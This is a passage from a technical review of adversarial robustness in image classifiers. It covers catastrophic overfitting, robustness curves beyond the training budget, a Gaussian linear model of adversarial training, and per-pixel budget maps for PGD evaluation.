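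Teymourian and colleagues explain the rise by the fixed length of the training step. FGSM at 8/255 always moves the full 8 levels, so training lowers the loss at that distance without accounting for the loss at shorter distances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 0.2 at the original picture, 4.0 after 3 levels and 0.1 after 8. A single step of 8 levels skips the high-loss region and produces a picture that is even easier to classify than the original. PGD, with steps of 2 levels, reaches that region and stays there. Plots of the loss around pictures from three datasets show the same shape in networks that have collapsed, with a bump close to the picture that flattens out further along the FGSM direction.

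Teymourian and colleagues call the dependence on particular step lengths "epsilon overfitting." When they trained with larger steps, the peak in FGSM accuracy moved to larger test budgets. Randomly varying the step length helps because it keeps the network from overfitting to a single attack distance.

The collapse often takes less than one pass through the training data. Teymourian and colleagues look for it by measuring the cosine similarity between the gradients before and after the training step. This similarity is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In one CIFAR-10 run, it began to drop about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. A sudden drop during training is better evidence of a collapse than a low value in a finished network, because a network can have a low value without having collapsed. Durgule measured a closely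 related quantity, the similarity between successive PGD gradients. At the first step, it averaged 0.758 for the Fashion-MNIST network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, yet the second network still scores 68.24% at 0.2.

Larger training budgets make catastrophic overfitting more likely. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a wider CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM had 74.72% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 2/255 and 0.00% at 12/255, where N-FGSM training still reached 30.17%. Mądry and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2017. Their wide CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM at 8/255 scored 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. They observed that at small budgets the loss is often close to linear around an image, so one long step ends up near the point that PGD would find. At larger budgets the loss can curve, so a single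 step may miss that point.

Chance and architecture also matter. When Teymourian and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 networks with FGSM-RS, the networks averaged 47.16% at 8/255, with a spread of only 0.35 points between runs. The closely related ResNet-18 averaged 15.95% with a spread of 21.98 points, as expected if some runs collapsed and others did not.

Catastrophic overfitting is easy to confuse with a steep fall beyond the training budget, because both end with accuracy near zero. The FGSM-trained network's accuracy under a proper attack is already 0.19% at 3/255, well inside its training budget, so it can hardly fall further at larger budgets.

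### Why accuracy falls so suddenly on MNIST

Mądry and colleagues plotted accuracy against test budget for two PGD-trained networks. Accuracy declined gradually on CIFAR-10, where the training budget was 8/255, but dropped sharply on MNIST shortly after the training budget of 0.3. They did not list values beyond the training budgets. Before the drop, the MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.8% on clean digits to 89.3% under their strongest PGD attack at 0.3, or about 76 of 255 intensity levels.

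The likely explanation is that most pixels in MNIST digits are nearly black or nearly white, with values close to 0 or 1. A program that rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 would remove most attacks entirely. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a near-black pixel from 0.02 to at most 0.32 and lower a near-white pixel from 0.97 to no less than 0.67. Both stay on their own side of 0.5, so the program outputs the same picture. With a budget of 0.48, the attacker can move the first pixel to 0.50 and the second to 0.49. Nearly all pixels start at about the same distance from 0.5, so they lose this protection at budgets within a few hundredths of each other.

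The network learned a softer version of this. Its first layer has 32 filters, and when Mądry and colleagues inspected it they found only 3 in use, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter looks at one pixel at a time and computes

ReLU(αx − β) = αx − β if this is positive, and 0 otherwise

so any pixel darker than β/α produces zero. With α = 1, an attack of size ε has no effect on the filter's output for pixels with values below β − ε. The following table works this out for an invented threshold of β = 0.35, when the attacker raises a near-black pixel and lowers a near-white one as far as the budget allows.

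| Budget | Near-black pixel (0.02) | Filter output | Near-white pixel (0.97) | Filter output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

At a budget of 0.30, the filter still outputs exactly zero for the dark background, and the digit stands out clearly. Pixels with a value of 0.02 lose this protection at 0.33, and completely black ones at 0.35. From then on, the attacker can change the filter's output across the whole background at once. By 0.47, the filter can practically no longer distinguish the background from the digit.

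The example also suggests why the drop comes soon after 0.3, even though an ideal threshold could block changes almost up to the grey-image limit of 0.5. Training at 0.3 requires a threshold that blocks changes of 0.3, but it doesn't reward one that blocks changes of 0.4, because no training attack is that large.

This shortcut doesn't work for colour photographs because their pixel values are spread over the whole range. Wherever the threshold lies, many pixels are within a few levels of it. Some will cross it at a budget of 1/255, others at 8/255 or 30/255, which fits a gradual decline in accuracy.

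Mądry and colleagues don't connect the filters with the drop, and thresholding can't be the whole explanation. They tried to build the learned features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled that network on every test image. One reason may be that the filter protects the background but, as the table shows, the output for a near-white pixel still falls from 0.62 to 0.32 at a budget of 0.30, and the later layers have to handle that change. The adversarially trained network also had sparse weights in its second layer, and its final layer was biased against some digits more than others.

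Other robust networks also have threshold filters. In *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, Gavrikov (2022) compared robust networks with ordinary ones and found many such filters in the first layer of the robust ones. Their presence alone therefore doesn't predict a sudden drop, because the pixel values also have to be bunched together. Fashion-MNIST pictures have black backgrounds but many mid-grey garments, so thresholding could explain part of the fall that Durgule measured, though this is a guess because Durgule did not examine the filters.

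### ImageNet classifiers and CLIP

Evidence beyond the training budget is harder to interpret for larger images. Djilani and colleagues ran black-box attacks on a robust ImageNet classifier at budgets up to 16/255, but even with more computation, the attacks were too weak to show how its accuracy changes as the budget grows. BASES, one of the stronger attacks, succeeded on only 2.56% of images at 4/255 with four times its original computation.

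Researchers have also recently studied larger budgets with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP can classify a picture without examples of the classes, by comparing the picture with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". This is called zero-shot classification. Developers make CLIP more robust by adversarial fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on perturbed pictures.

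*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses much smaller budgets. It fine-tunes CLIP with a two-step attack at 1/255 and describes tests at 2/255 and 4/255 as "stronger attacks". Its best version averages 55.84% accuracy on clean pictures and 38.39% at 1/255, so accuracy drops by more than 17 points at the first level of perturbation, compared with 3 points for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network. If CLIP's accuracy kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero shortly after 3/255, without any sudden change at the training budget.

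*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) tested four fine-tuning methods at 4/255 with 100 PGD steps. It fine-tuned the models on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and tested them zero-shot on 15 other datasets.

| Method | Tiny-ImageNet | Average of 15 zero-shot datasets |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 1.63% | 2.31% |
| PMG-AFT | 4.94% | 6.47% |
| TGA-ZSR | 16.76% | 7.13% |
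| SAFT-L | 15.92% | 8.65% |

All four averages are low, but accuracy varies widely across the datasets behind them. SAFT-L, the paper's own method, keeps 43.40% accuracy on STL-10, which has ten broad classes such as cars and birds, and 0.00% on a dataset of aircraft models. Four of the 15 datasets account for 84% of its total score. A curve averaged over all 15 could decline smoothly even if accuracy on individual datasets collapsed at different budgets, so evaluators should plot each dataset separately before describing the curve's shape.

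Low accuracy at 4/255 also doesn't show that accuracy fell suddenly. Showing that requires the same model's accuracy at its training budget and at several points in between. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) comes closer to this by running AutoAttack at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 to track how accuracy degrades, whereas many papers use only 8/255.

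### When a curve deserves to be called a cliff

Points lost per 1/255 are a poor test for a cliff. By that measure, the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network (3.3 to 4.3 points) falls faster beyond its training budget than the Fashion-MNIST network trained at 0.1 (2.5 points). The Fashion-MNIST network has the more abrupt curve because it was so flat before. A more useful measure divides the loss beyond the training budget by the loss inside it:

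cliff ratio = [A(ε_train) − A(2ε_train)] / [A(0) − A(ε_train)]

where A(ε) is robust accuracy at budget ε. For the Fashion-MNIST network this is 64.63/13.04, or about 5. For the CIFAR-10 network, a straight line between 13/255 and 17/255 puts accuracy at 16/255 at about 20.3%, so the ratio is 30.3/28.8, or about 1.05. TRADES comes out at 1.0 and ATAS at 0.7.

The ratio is limited because accuracy can't fall below zero. The CIFAR-10 network has 50.60% accuracy at its training budget, so its ratio could not exceed 1.8 however suddenly it failed. A shorter range is therefore a useful second check. Between 8/255 and 9/255, the network loses 4.7 points, compared with an average of 3.6 points per level up to 8/255. A sudden failure could have removed most of the remaining 50 points in that step. Although the decline is gradual, a large enough attack still defeats the network, which misclassifies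 83% of pictures at 17/255.

The attack must also be about equally thorough below and above the training budget. Guesmi and Shafique used attacks that did not account for their randomised filters, and accuracy fell only from 76.71% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to 69.30% at 3.0. This ℓ2 curve is no more reliable than their ℓ∞ curve for the same kind of attack.

Finally, a cliff should result from where training stopped, but some drops in accuracy would happen to any network because the perturbations have destroyed the picture. The natural control is a second network trained at a larger budget, like Durgule's network trained at 0.2. Mądry and colleagues do not report such a control for MNIST, where accuracy starts to drop at about 0.3, not far below the grey-image limit of 0.5.

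Durgule's network is the best-documented candidate for a cliff among these cases, with a high ratio, the same attack at both budgets and a suitable control. However, there is no accuracy measurement between 0.1 and 0.2. Accuracy of 15% at 0.12 would mean a cliff at the edge of the training budget, whereas 60% at 0.12 and 40% at 0.15 would mean a steep but steady slope.

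## A linear model in which the whole curve can be calculated

The measured curves have gaps between the tested budgets, and each point is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. In a much simpler setting with two classes, Gaussian noise and a linear classifier, the worst attack has a formula. Robust accuracy can therefore be computed exactly at every budget, and a fall in accuracy can be traced to the features that cause it.

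### Robust accuracy as a formula

Suppose an input x has d features and belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1 with equal probability. Feature j has mean μ_j in class +1 and −μ_j in class −1, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight w_j and predicts the class from the sign of the weighted sum w·x. It is correct when y(w·x) is positive. This quantity has mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂.

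As in a PGD step, the worst attack moves every feature by its full budget b_j in the direction that lowers y(w·x), and each move lowers it by b_j|w_j|. Here the gradient is w everywhere, so a single step is enough. The classifier is still correct if y(w·x) was larger than the total reduction:

robust accuracy = Φ(z), where z = (w·μ − Σ b_j|w_j|) / (σ‖w‖₂)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. It is 50% at z = 0, 84.1% at z = 1 and 97.7% at z = 2. If all the budgets equal ε, the formula becomes

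z = w·μ / (σ‖w‖₂) − (ε/σ) · ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the |w_j|. As the budget grows, z falls in a straight line at a rate set by ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derive the same formula for attacks limited by any norm, with a matching "dual" norm of w in place of ‖w‖₁.

### What adversarial training does to the weights

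With unlimited data, adversarial training with budgets a_j amounts to choosing the weights that make z as large as possible when b_j = a_j. Each weight should have the same sign as its mean, so the numerator of z becomes Σ |w_j|(|μ_j| − a_j). A feature with |μ_j| below a_j can only lower this sum, so its best weight is zero. For the remaining features, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that z is largest when the weights are proportional to the terms in brackets:

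w_j = sign(μ_j) · max(|μ_j| − a_j, 0)

Training therefore shrinks every mean by the training budget and drops features whose means are no larger than that. Statisticians call this soft thresholding. Dobriban and colleagues prove that it gives the best linear classifier for equal ℓ∞ budgets, even when one class is more common than the other, which only adds a constant to the decision rule. They also show that, if the classifier has no constant term, minimising any strictly decreasing loss (such as logistic loss) on the perturbed inputs gives the same weights.

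A more complicated classifier would do no better. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proves this by having the attacker shift the two classes towards each other. The attacker moves feature j by |μ_j| or a_j, whichever is smaller. If |μ_j| ≤ a_j, the feature then has the same distribution in both classes and carries no information about the class. Otherwise, the class means are still |μ_j| − a_j from zero. Under the worst attack, the linear classifier with soft-thresholded weights makes no more errors than the best possible classifier makes on these shifted, overlapping classes. The proof covers any closed, convex set of perturbations that is symmetric around zero, so it also applies when the budgets are unequal. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) restates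 the result in closed form for correlated noise.

### A worked case

Take four strong features with mean 0.8 and 100 weak ones with mean 0.2, and let σ = 1. The features are not pixel values and have no upper or lower limit. Training at 0 leaves the weights equal to the means. Training at 0.1 reduces them to 0.7 and 0.1, and training at 0.2 reduces them to 0.6 and 0. The formula then gives these accuracies:

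| Training budget | ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ | Test 0 | Test 0.1 | Test 0.2 | Test 0.3 | Test 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.06 | 99.5% | 95.1% | 77.3% | 43.8% | 14.4% |
| 0.1 | 7.44 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 83.6% | 59.2% | 30.5% |
| 0.2 | 2.00 | 94.5% | 91.9% | 88.5% | 84.1% | 78.8% |

For the middle row, w·μ is 4 × 0.7 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 4.24, ‖w‖₁ is 12.8 and ‖w‖₂ is 1.72. At a test budget of 0.2, z is (4.24 − 0.2 × 12.8)/1.72 = 0.98, which gives an accuracy of 83.6%.

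The curves cross because the classifiers with the highest clean accuracy also lose accuracy fastest as the test budget grows. The classifier trained at 0.1 overtakes the one trained at 0 at a test budget of about 0.06, and the one trained at 0.2 overtakes the one trained at 0.1 at about 0.16. Each classifier is the best possible at its own training budget, and two different straight lines cross at most once, so the crossing must lie between the two training budgets. At test budgets above both, the classifier trained with the larger budget stays ahead. Other classifiers need not follow this rule, and Risse and colleagues construct pairs whose curves cross at any chosen set of points.

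Any classifier would lose some accuracy as attacks grow beyond the training budget. The classifier trained at 0.1 drops from 95.7% to 83.6% when the test budget doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, but the best possible accuracy at 0.2 is 88.5%. About 7 of the 12 points lost were unavoidable, and the other 5 were lost because the classifier was trained at 0.1. At 0.4 the best possible accuracy is 78.8%, so the smaller training budget accounts for 48 of the 65 points lost.

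Training at 0.3 or 0.4 would give the same classifier as training at 0.2, because the weak features are already gone and the strong ones shrink equally. At 0.8 the strong features are gone too, so the classifier can only guess.

None of these curves changes abruptly at the training budget, but the classifier trained at 0.1 still has a cliff ratio of 3.4, because Φ is flat when z is large and steep near zero. A ratio well above 1 is therefore weak evidence that a network's behaviour changes at its training budget. Converting accuracies back to z is a better check. For the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Teymourian and colleagues, z falls almost linearly, by 0.09 to 0.11 per 1/255, over the whole measured range. For Durgule's Fashion-MNIST network trained at 0.1, z falls by 0.47 up to the training budget and by 1.99 over the next 0.1. The Fashion-MNIST drop is too abrupt for this model, although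 the comparison is imperfect because the model has two classes and both networks have ten.

### Why many weak features make the curve steep

In the example, the sign of a single weak feature gives the right class 57.9% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a strong one. But the 100 weak features together reach 97.7% accuracy on clean inputs, while the four strong ones reach 94.5%, because independent noise partly cancels when many features are added up.

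With k equally weighted features, the noise in the sum grows with √k, but the attack grows with k because the attacker's changes don't cancel. Relative to the noise, the attack therefore grows with √k, which equals ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ for k equal weights. For the 100 weak features alone, z = 2 − 10ε, and for the four strong ones alone, z = 1.6 − 2ε. The weak group is more accurate when there is no attack, but it falls to chance at ε = 0.2, while the strong group stays above chance until ε = 0.8.

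When the weights are unequal, the square of the ratio can be read as the effective number of features. This number is 82 after training at 0, 55 at 0.1 and 4 at 0.2. The rate of decline is its square root, divided by σ. Training at 0.1 slows the decline so little because it halves the weak weights but leaves all 100 features with nonzero weight.

Dan and colleagues give an extreme case that compares two problems. The first has d features, each with mean 6/√d, and the second has a single useful feature with mean 6. The two are equally easy without an attack. At a budget of 6/√d, no classifier can do better than guessing on the first, while z on the second falls only from 6 to 6 − 6/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and that budget is about 0.11.

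A widely used example in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) combines one strong feature with many weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class with probability p, so a classifier that uses it alone has accuracy p at every budget below 1. Göpfert and colleagues compare this classifier with one that averages the weak features, which is more accurate on clean inputs but loses its robustness once the budget reaches twice the weak features' mean. The attacker can then turn a mean of +μ into −μ, so the weak features indicate the wrong class. *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (2022) reports that a classifier dominated by weak features has over 99% accuracy on clean inputs and less than 0.2% under attack at such budgets. In the worked case, the classifier trained with a budget of 0 still has 14.4% accuracy at an attack budget of 0.4 because the strong features still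 favour the right class. The more features share the signal, the smaller the budget needed to reverse them. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) use a budget of 20/√d, where d is the number of weak features, which gives 0.2 for 10,000 features and 0.02 for a million.

Crossings also require more than one kind of feature. If all the means were equal, soft thresholding would shrink them equally, and every training budget below the common mean would produce the same classifier. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) study a related model in which the strength and shape of the attack can differ between training and testing. They find that all kinds of adversarial training perform equally well when there is only one type of feature and plenty of data.

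Whether the curves cross also depends on the norm. An ℓ2 attacker with budget ε can lower y(w·x) by ε‖w‖₂, so z falls by ε/σ for every linear classifier, however many features it uses. The curves never cross, and as Bhagoji and colleagues point out, the same classifier is optimal at every budget. This holds only when the noise is equally large in all features. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the optimal ℓ2 weights for general noise. For independent features with noise σ_j, they are μ_j/(σ_j² + τ), where τ rises with the training budget. A larger budget therefore reduces the extra weight that ordinary training gives to features with little noise.

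### Unequal budgets and their uniform equivalent

In the formula for z, the budgets appear only in the sum Σ b_j|w_j|. A budget map therefore has exactly the same effect as a uniform budget that gives the same sum:

ε_eq = Σ b_j|w_j| / Σ|w_j|

This equivalent uniform budget is an average of the b_j, weighted by how heavily the classifier uses each feature, so it lies between the smallest and the largest b_j.

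The table shows its effect when the plain average of the 104 budgets stays at 0.1. Each cell gives accuracy, with the equivalent uniform budget in brackets.

| Budget on strong / weak features | Trained at 0 | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.1 | 95.1% (0.100) | 95.7% (0.100) | 91.9% (0.100) |
| 0.8 / 0.072 | 84.1% (0.172) | 77.2% (0.231) | 50.0% (0.800) |
| 0 / 0.104 | 96.0% (0.090) | 96.9% (0.081) | 94.5% (0.000) |

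Concentrating the budget on four features does as much damage to the classifier trained at 0.1 as more than doubling the budget on every feature. Moving it all to the weak features makes the attack slightly milder than a uniform one. The average budget is a poor measure of an attack's strength because it counts a change to a feature with weight 0.7 the same as an equal change to one with weight 0.1.

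The 0.8 / 0.072 map also reverses the ranking. Training at 0.2 gives the best protection against large uniform attacks, but the classifier then relies on only the four strong features, and an attacker who can move each of them by 0.8 reduces its accuracy to chance. The classifier trained at 0 also uses the weak features, so it does better under this attack. Training on this map would drop the strong features instead and keep 90.0% accuracy under the attack.

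### With limited data

All these figures apply to a classifier whose training finds the means exactly. In practice, training has to estimate them from n examples. Dan and colleagues show that if a classifier estimates the means and the noise and then applies the optimal formula, its excess error over the ideal classifier shrinks in proportion to d/n. Standard image classifiers often have too few training examples for this excess to be negligible.

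A larger training budget can increase robust error. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) finds this in linear classifiers with 1,000 features trained on only 50 examples. The attacks in that experiment change only the one feature that determines the class, so the result does not apply directly to ℓ∞ attacks on all features.

Tampering with the training data can also raise the training budget needed to remove the weak features. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022), an adversary strengthens these features in the training data by ε, raising their mean from η to η + ε. Soft thresholding then removes them only if the training budget is at least η + ε. At any smaller budget, the trained classifier still uses all of them.

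### What carries over to deep networks

Near a given image, a network behaves roughly like a linear classifier, with the gradient of its margin in place of w. We can then apply the formula for the equivalent uniform budget to each image by replacing |w_j| with the size of the gradient for pixel j. But gradients differ between images, so the same budget map may be equivalent to a uniform budget of 6/255 on one image and 12/255 on another, and no single number describes its effect on the whole test set.

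The gradient also changes as the attack moves the image. In the threshold filter described for MNIST, the gradient for a dark background pixel is zero until the attack pushes the pixel past the threshold, so the linear formula would wrongly predict that changing that pixel has no effect, whatever the budget. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that results on random noise for linear classifiers extend to networks when the decision boundaries between pairs of classes are flat enough. Assuming this flatness becomes less safe as the attack goes further beyond the training budget.

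There is some evidence that real models lose robustness through weak features. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* compares the weight that trained models give each pixel with the pixel's correlation with the label. Standard models give weight even to very weakly correlated pixels, while adversarially trained ones rely on a small number of strongly correlated pixels. When the researchers trained models on only the most correlated pixels and then added weaker ones, beyond a certain point clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. Soft thresholding predicts this pattern, although a deep network can also combine many pixels into a feature, and the correlations of individual pixels don't measure that feature's strength.

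The Gaussian model's accuracies don't carry over to real networks. In the model, training reaches the best possible accuracy at its own budget, but real networks fall short of it. Bhagoji and colleagues computed a lower limit on the error of any classifier for pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. If two images from different classes are close enough for the attacker to turn both into the same image, every classifier must get at least one of them wrong. Adversarially trained networks made more errors than this limit under ℓ2 PGD attacks, and the gap widened as the budget grew. On CIFAR-10, training did not converge at ℓ2 budgets above 1.5.

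The loss of clean accuracy may also differ for more flexible classifiers. In the worked case, training at 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by five points. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) shows that for sufficiently flexible classifiers, robustness need only move the decision boundary by a distance of order ε or √ε, depending on how regular the ideal boundary is. That distance does not directly give the number of extra errors.

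Dobriban and colleagues find effects with three Gaussian classes in a row that the two-class model lacks. The most robust linear rule sometimes never predicts the middle class, because an attacker can push most of that class's inputs across one of its two boundaries. A small change in the class proportions can make the optimal rule switch abruptly between predicting the middle class for some inputs and never predicting it.

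Gradient masking can make the linear formula badly wrong, because a gradient close to zero suggests a slow decline even where a small perturbation changes the classification. An equivalent uniform budget computed from a network's gradients is therefore an estimate, and an evaluator has to check it by attacking the network with the budget map itself.

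## Giving some pixels a larger budget than others

To test a deep network against a budget map, an evaluator has to adapt PGD to each pixel's limit and then choose a uniform attack for comparison.

### Scale and shape

A budget map limits each colour value separately:

|δ_j| ≤ b_j

The budget for pixel j can be written as b_j = s · v_j, where the scale s is the largest budget in the map and the shape v assigns each pixel a number from 0 to 1. Suppose a network's training budget is 8/255, and a map allows 16/255 on the object and 4/255 on the background. Then s is 16/255, and v_j is 1 on the object and 0.25 on the background. The attack exceeds the training budget only on the object. Doubling s to 32/255 raises the background budget to 8/255, which equals the training budget.

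Uniform scaling is the case in which every v_j equals 1. For any fixed shape, accuracy cannot rise as s grows, so an evaluator can plot an ordinary robustness curve with s on the horizontal axis.

### PGD with a budget map

PGD needs two changes. Each pixel's step becomes proportional to its budget, and each pixel has its own clipping range:

x_next,j = clip( x_now,j + κ · b_j · sign(g_j) ), with limits x_j − b_j and x_j + b_j

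Here g_j is the gradient entry for pixel j, x_j is the pixel's original value, and κ is a fraction, such as 1/4, that is the same for all pixels. This is ordinary PGD with each pixel's change measured as a fraction of its own budget, u_j = δ_j/b_j. Every u_j has to stay between −1 and 1, and a step of κ in u_j is a step of κ · b_j in the pixel.

Proportional steps matter because the map can contain very different budgets. Using the same step of 2/255 for every pixel would be slow for a pixel with a budget of 32/255, but would make a pixel with a budget of 1/255 jump from one end of its range to the other whenever its gradient changed sign. With κ = 1/4, both pixels cross their ranges in eight steps and can take values in between, while a pixel with a budget of zero stays fixed.

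Clipping each pixel separately gives the nearest allowed picture, because the limit on one pixel doesn't depend on the values of the others. A second clip keeps the values between 0 and 1, as usual.

### The bracketing rule

Accuracy under a budget map always lies between two points on the uniform robustness curve. Call the smallest and largest budgets in the map b_min and b_max. Like the rectangle between two squares in the first section, the map allows every perturbation within a uniform budget of b_min and none outside a uniform budget of b_max. Therefore

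A(b_max) ≤ A(map) ≤ A(b_min)

where A is true robust accuracy.

The width of this bracket is the share of images whose breaking distance is above b_min and at most b_max. For budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, this share is half for the invented network A from the first section and zero for network B. Network B's accuracy is therefore 70% under every map that uses those two budgets, regardless of which pixels get the larger one.

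The bracket is therefore wide where accuracy falls steeply as the budget grows. For Durgule's Fashion-MNIST network trained at 0.1, a map with budgets from 0.1 to 0.2 has a bracket of 8.35% to 72.98%. For the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Teymourian and colleagues, a map with budgets from 9/255 to 17/255 has a bracket of 16.96% to 45.94%. The rule doesn't help with a map that allows no change to most pixels and any change to the rest, because b_min is then 0 and b_max is 1, and the bracket runs from zero to clean accuracy.

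Narrowing the bracket requires more information about the network, because both ends are attainable. On a map with only two budget levels, accuracy is A(b_min) if the network's output depends only on the pixels with the smaller budget, and A(b_max) if it depends only on the pixels with the larger budget.

The rule holds for true accuracies, but an attack gives only upper bounds on them. Measured accuracy at b_min is still a valid upper bound on accuracy under the map, but measured accuracy at b_max is not a valid lower bound, because the true accuracy at b_max may be lower. The rule also provides a check on the attack. If measured accuracy is higher under the map than at b_min, the attack with the map has missed some successful perturbations, and the evaluator can fix this by reusing those found at b_min.

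### What to hold equal

Whether an uneven attack is stronger than a uniform one depends on which uniform attack it is compared with. Suppose a picture has four pixels, and moving each by one level in its worst direction lowers the network's margin by 3, 2, 2 and 2 units respectively. A uniform budget of 8 levels lowers the margin by 8 × (3 + 2 + 2 + 2) = 72 units. The table compares this uniform budget with a map that gives the first pixel four times the budget of each of the others. The map is scaled in four ways, each matching the uniform budget by a different measure.

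| Quantity held equal | Budgets in levels | Reduction in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform attack | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 72 |
| Maximum | 8, 2, 2, 2 | 36 |
| ℓ2 size, √(Σb_j²) | 14.7, 3.7, 3.7, 3.7 | 66 |
| Mean | 18.3, 4.6, 4.6, 4.6 | 82 |
| Volume, b₁ · b₂ · b₃ · b₄ | 22.6, 5.7, 5.7, 5.7 | 102 |

The uneven attack is weaker than the uniform one if we match the maximum or the ℓ2 size, and stronger if we match the mean or the volume. The budgets increase down the table for every uneven shape, because the maximum of a list is at least its root mean square, which is at least its mean, which is at least its geometric mean. If the maximums are equal, an uneven map can never be stronger than the uniform one, because the uniform map allows every perturbation that the uneven one does.

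Volume is the least intuitive of these measures. In *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, Li, Ji and colleagues report a case in which one region around a Fashion-MNIST picture is on average 1.41 times as wide as another. The picture has 784 pixels, so the volumes differ by a factor of 1.41^784, or about 10^117. Researchers usually take the 784th root of the volume to get an average width, which is the geometric mean of the budgets. This doesn't help if the map gives even one pixel a budget of zero, because the volume is then zero.

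Li and colleagues also measured a case in which the verdict changes. They estimated which pixels of an MNIST digit were weakest, then ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small perturbation that fools the classifier, once on all pixels and once on only the weakest. The target was a small convolutional network without adversarial training, and both attacks fooled the network on every image. Pixel values ranged from −1 to 1.

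| Average size of the perturbation | All pixels | Weakest pixels only |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 415 | 57 |
| Sum of all changes (ℓ1) | 28.8 | 19.5 |
| ℓ2 size | 2.22 | 3.04 |
| Largest single change | 0.58 | 1.11 |

Concentrating the attack reduced its total change by a third but increased its ℓ2 size by 37% and nearly doubled its largest change.

With an ℓ2 budget of 5, PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 20.84% when it could change every pixel and to 15.35% when it could change only the weakest ones. Li and colleagues describe the restricted attack as a stronger threat, but at the same budget the unrestricted attacker can use every perturbation available to the restricted one, so true accuracy cannot be lower under the restriction. The 5.5-point gap shows that unrestricted PGD missed some perturbations that fool the network, and that knowing which pixels were weak helped PGD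 find them.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, both versions left accuracy at 38.75% and changed 462.5 pixels on average, so the restriction seems to have barely constrained PGD.

### Shaped budgets for malware, credit and spam

The most extensive training experiments with uneven budgets do not use images. Erdemir and colleagues worked with tables of features, such as the byte counts of a program or the savings of a loan applicant, and replaced the usual limit on δ with

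‖Ωδ‖_p ≤ ε

where Ω is a matrix. If p is ∞ and Ω is diagonal, this is a budget map with b_j = ε/Ω_jj. Their experiments used p = 2, which allows an ellipsoid instead of a box, so a large change to one feature leaves less room for the others.

One version of Ω gives larger budgets to features that correlate strongly with the label, and another does the same for features with high Shapley values, which measure how much a feature contributes to a prediction. A third is a mask that allows changes only to features a real attacker can alter. The Mahalanobis version uses the covariance of the data, so a change that follows an existing pattern in the data uses less of the budget. In the credit data, loan size and repayment time have a correlation of 0.62, so raising both uses less of the budget than raising one and lowering the other. The covariance can come from all the data or only from the class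 that the attacker wants to imitate.

The classifiers were small fully connected networks, and the test attacks came from other researchers. The table shows the share of attacks each classifier caught after training with either a uniform ℓ2 limit or the Mahalanobis limit for the imitated class.

| Data | Average ‖δ‖₂ in training | Uniform | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 11 | 89.3% | 90.9% |
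| Windows malware | 25 | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| PDF malware | 1 | 87.4% | 92.9% |
| Credit | 0.3 | 66.4% | 69.0% |
| Credit | 1 | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Twitter spam | 0.3 | 58.3% | 67.9% |
| Twitter spam | 0.7 | 89.6% | 89.1% |
| Twitter spam | 1 | 87.3% | 92.5% |

Shaped budgets usually help, but often by only a point or two, and in one row they do slightly worse. The credit results deserve little weight. They come from 155 attacked applications, and 70% of applicants in the dataset are good risks, so approving everyone would be right about as often as the classifier with ordinary training (69.7%).

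On Windows malware, the mask worked much better than the Mahalanobis limit, and the classifier trained with it caught 95.8% of attacks at a training size of 25. The attacks in that test pad a file with extra bytes, which affects only three groups of features, and the mask restricts training to those three. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing in advance what the attacker could change, which isn't possible when the attacker can alter any pixel of a photograph.

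Erdemir and colleagues matched the two kinds of training by the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations, so some shaped perturbations could still be much longer than the uniform ones. A further experiment on the spam data suggests that this difference may have a large effect. In that experiment, they attacked the classifiers with ordinary, uniform ℓ2 PGD, including at sizes beyond the training average of 0.3. The combined version in the table applies the Mahalanobis limit and then caps each perturbation at the uniform limit.

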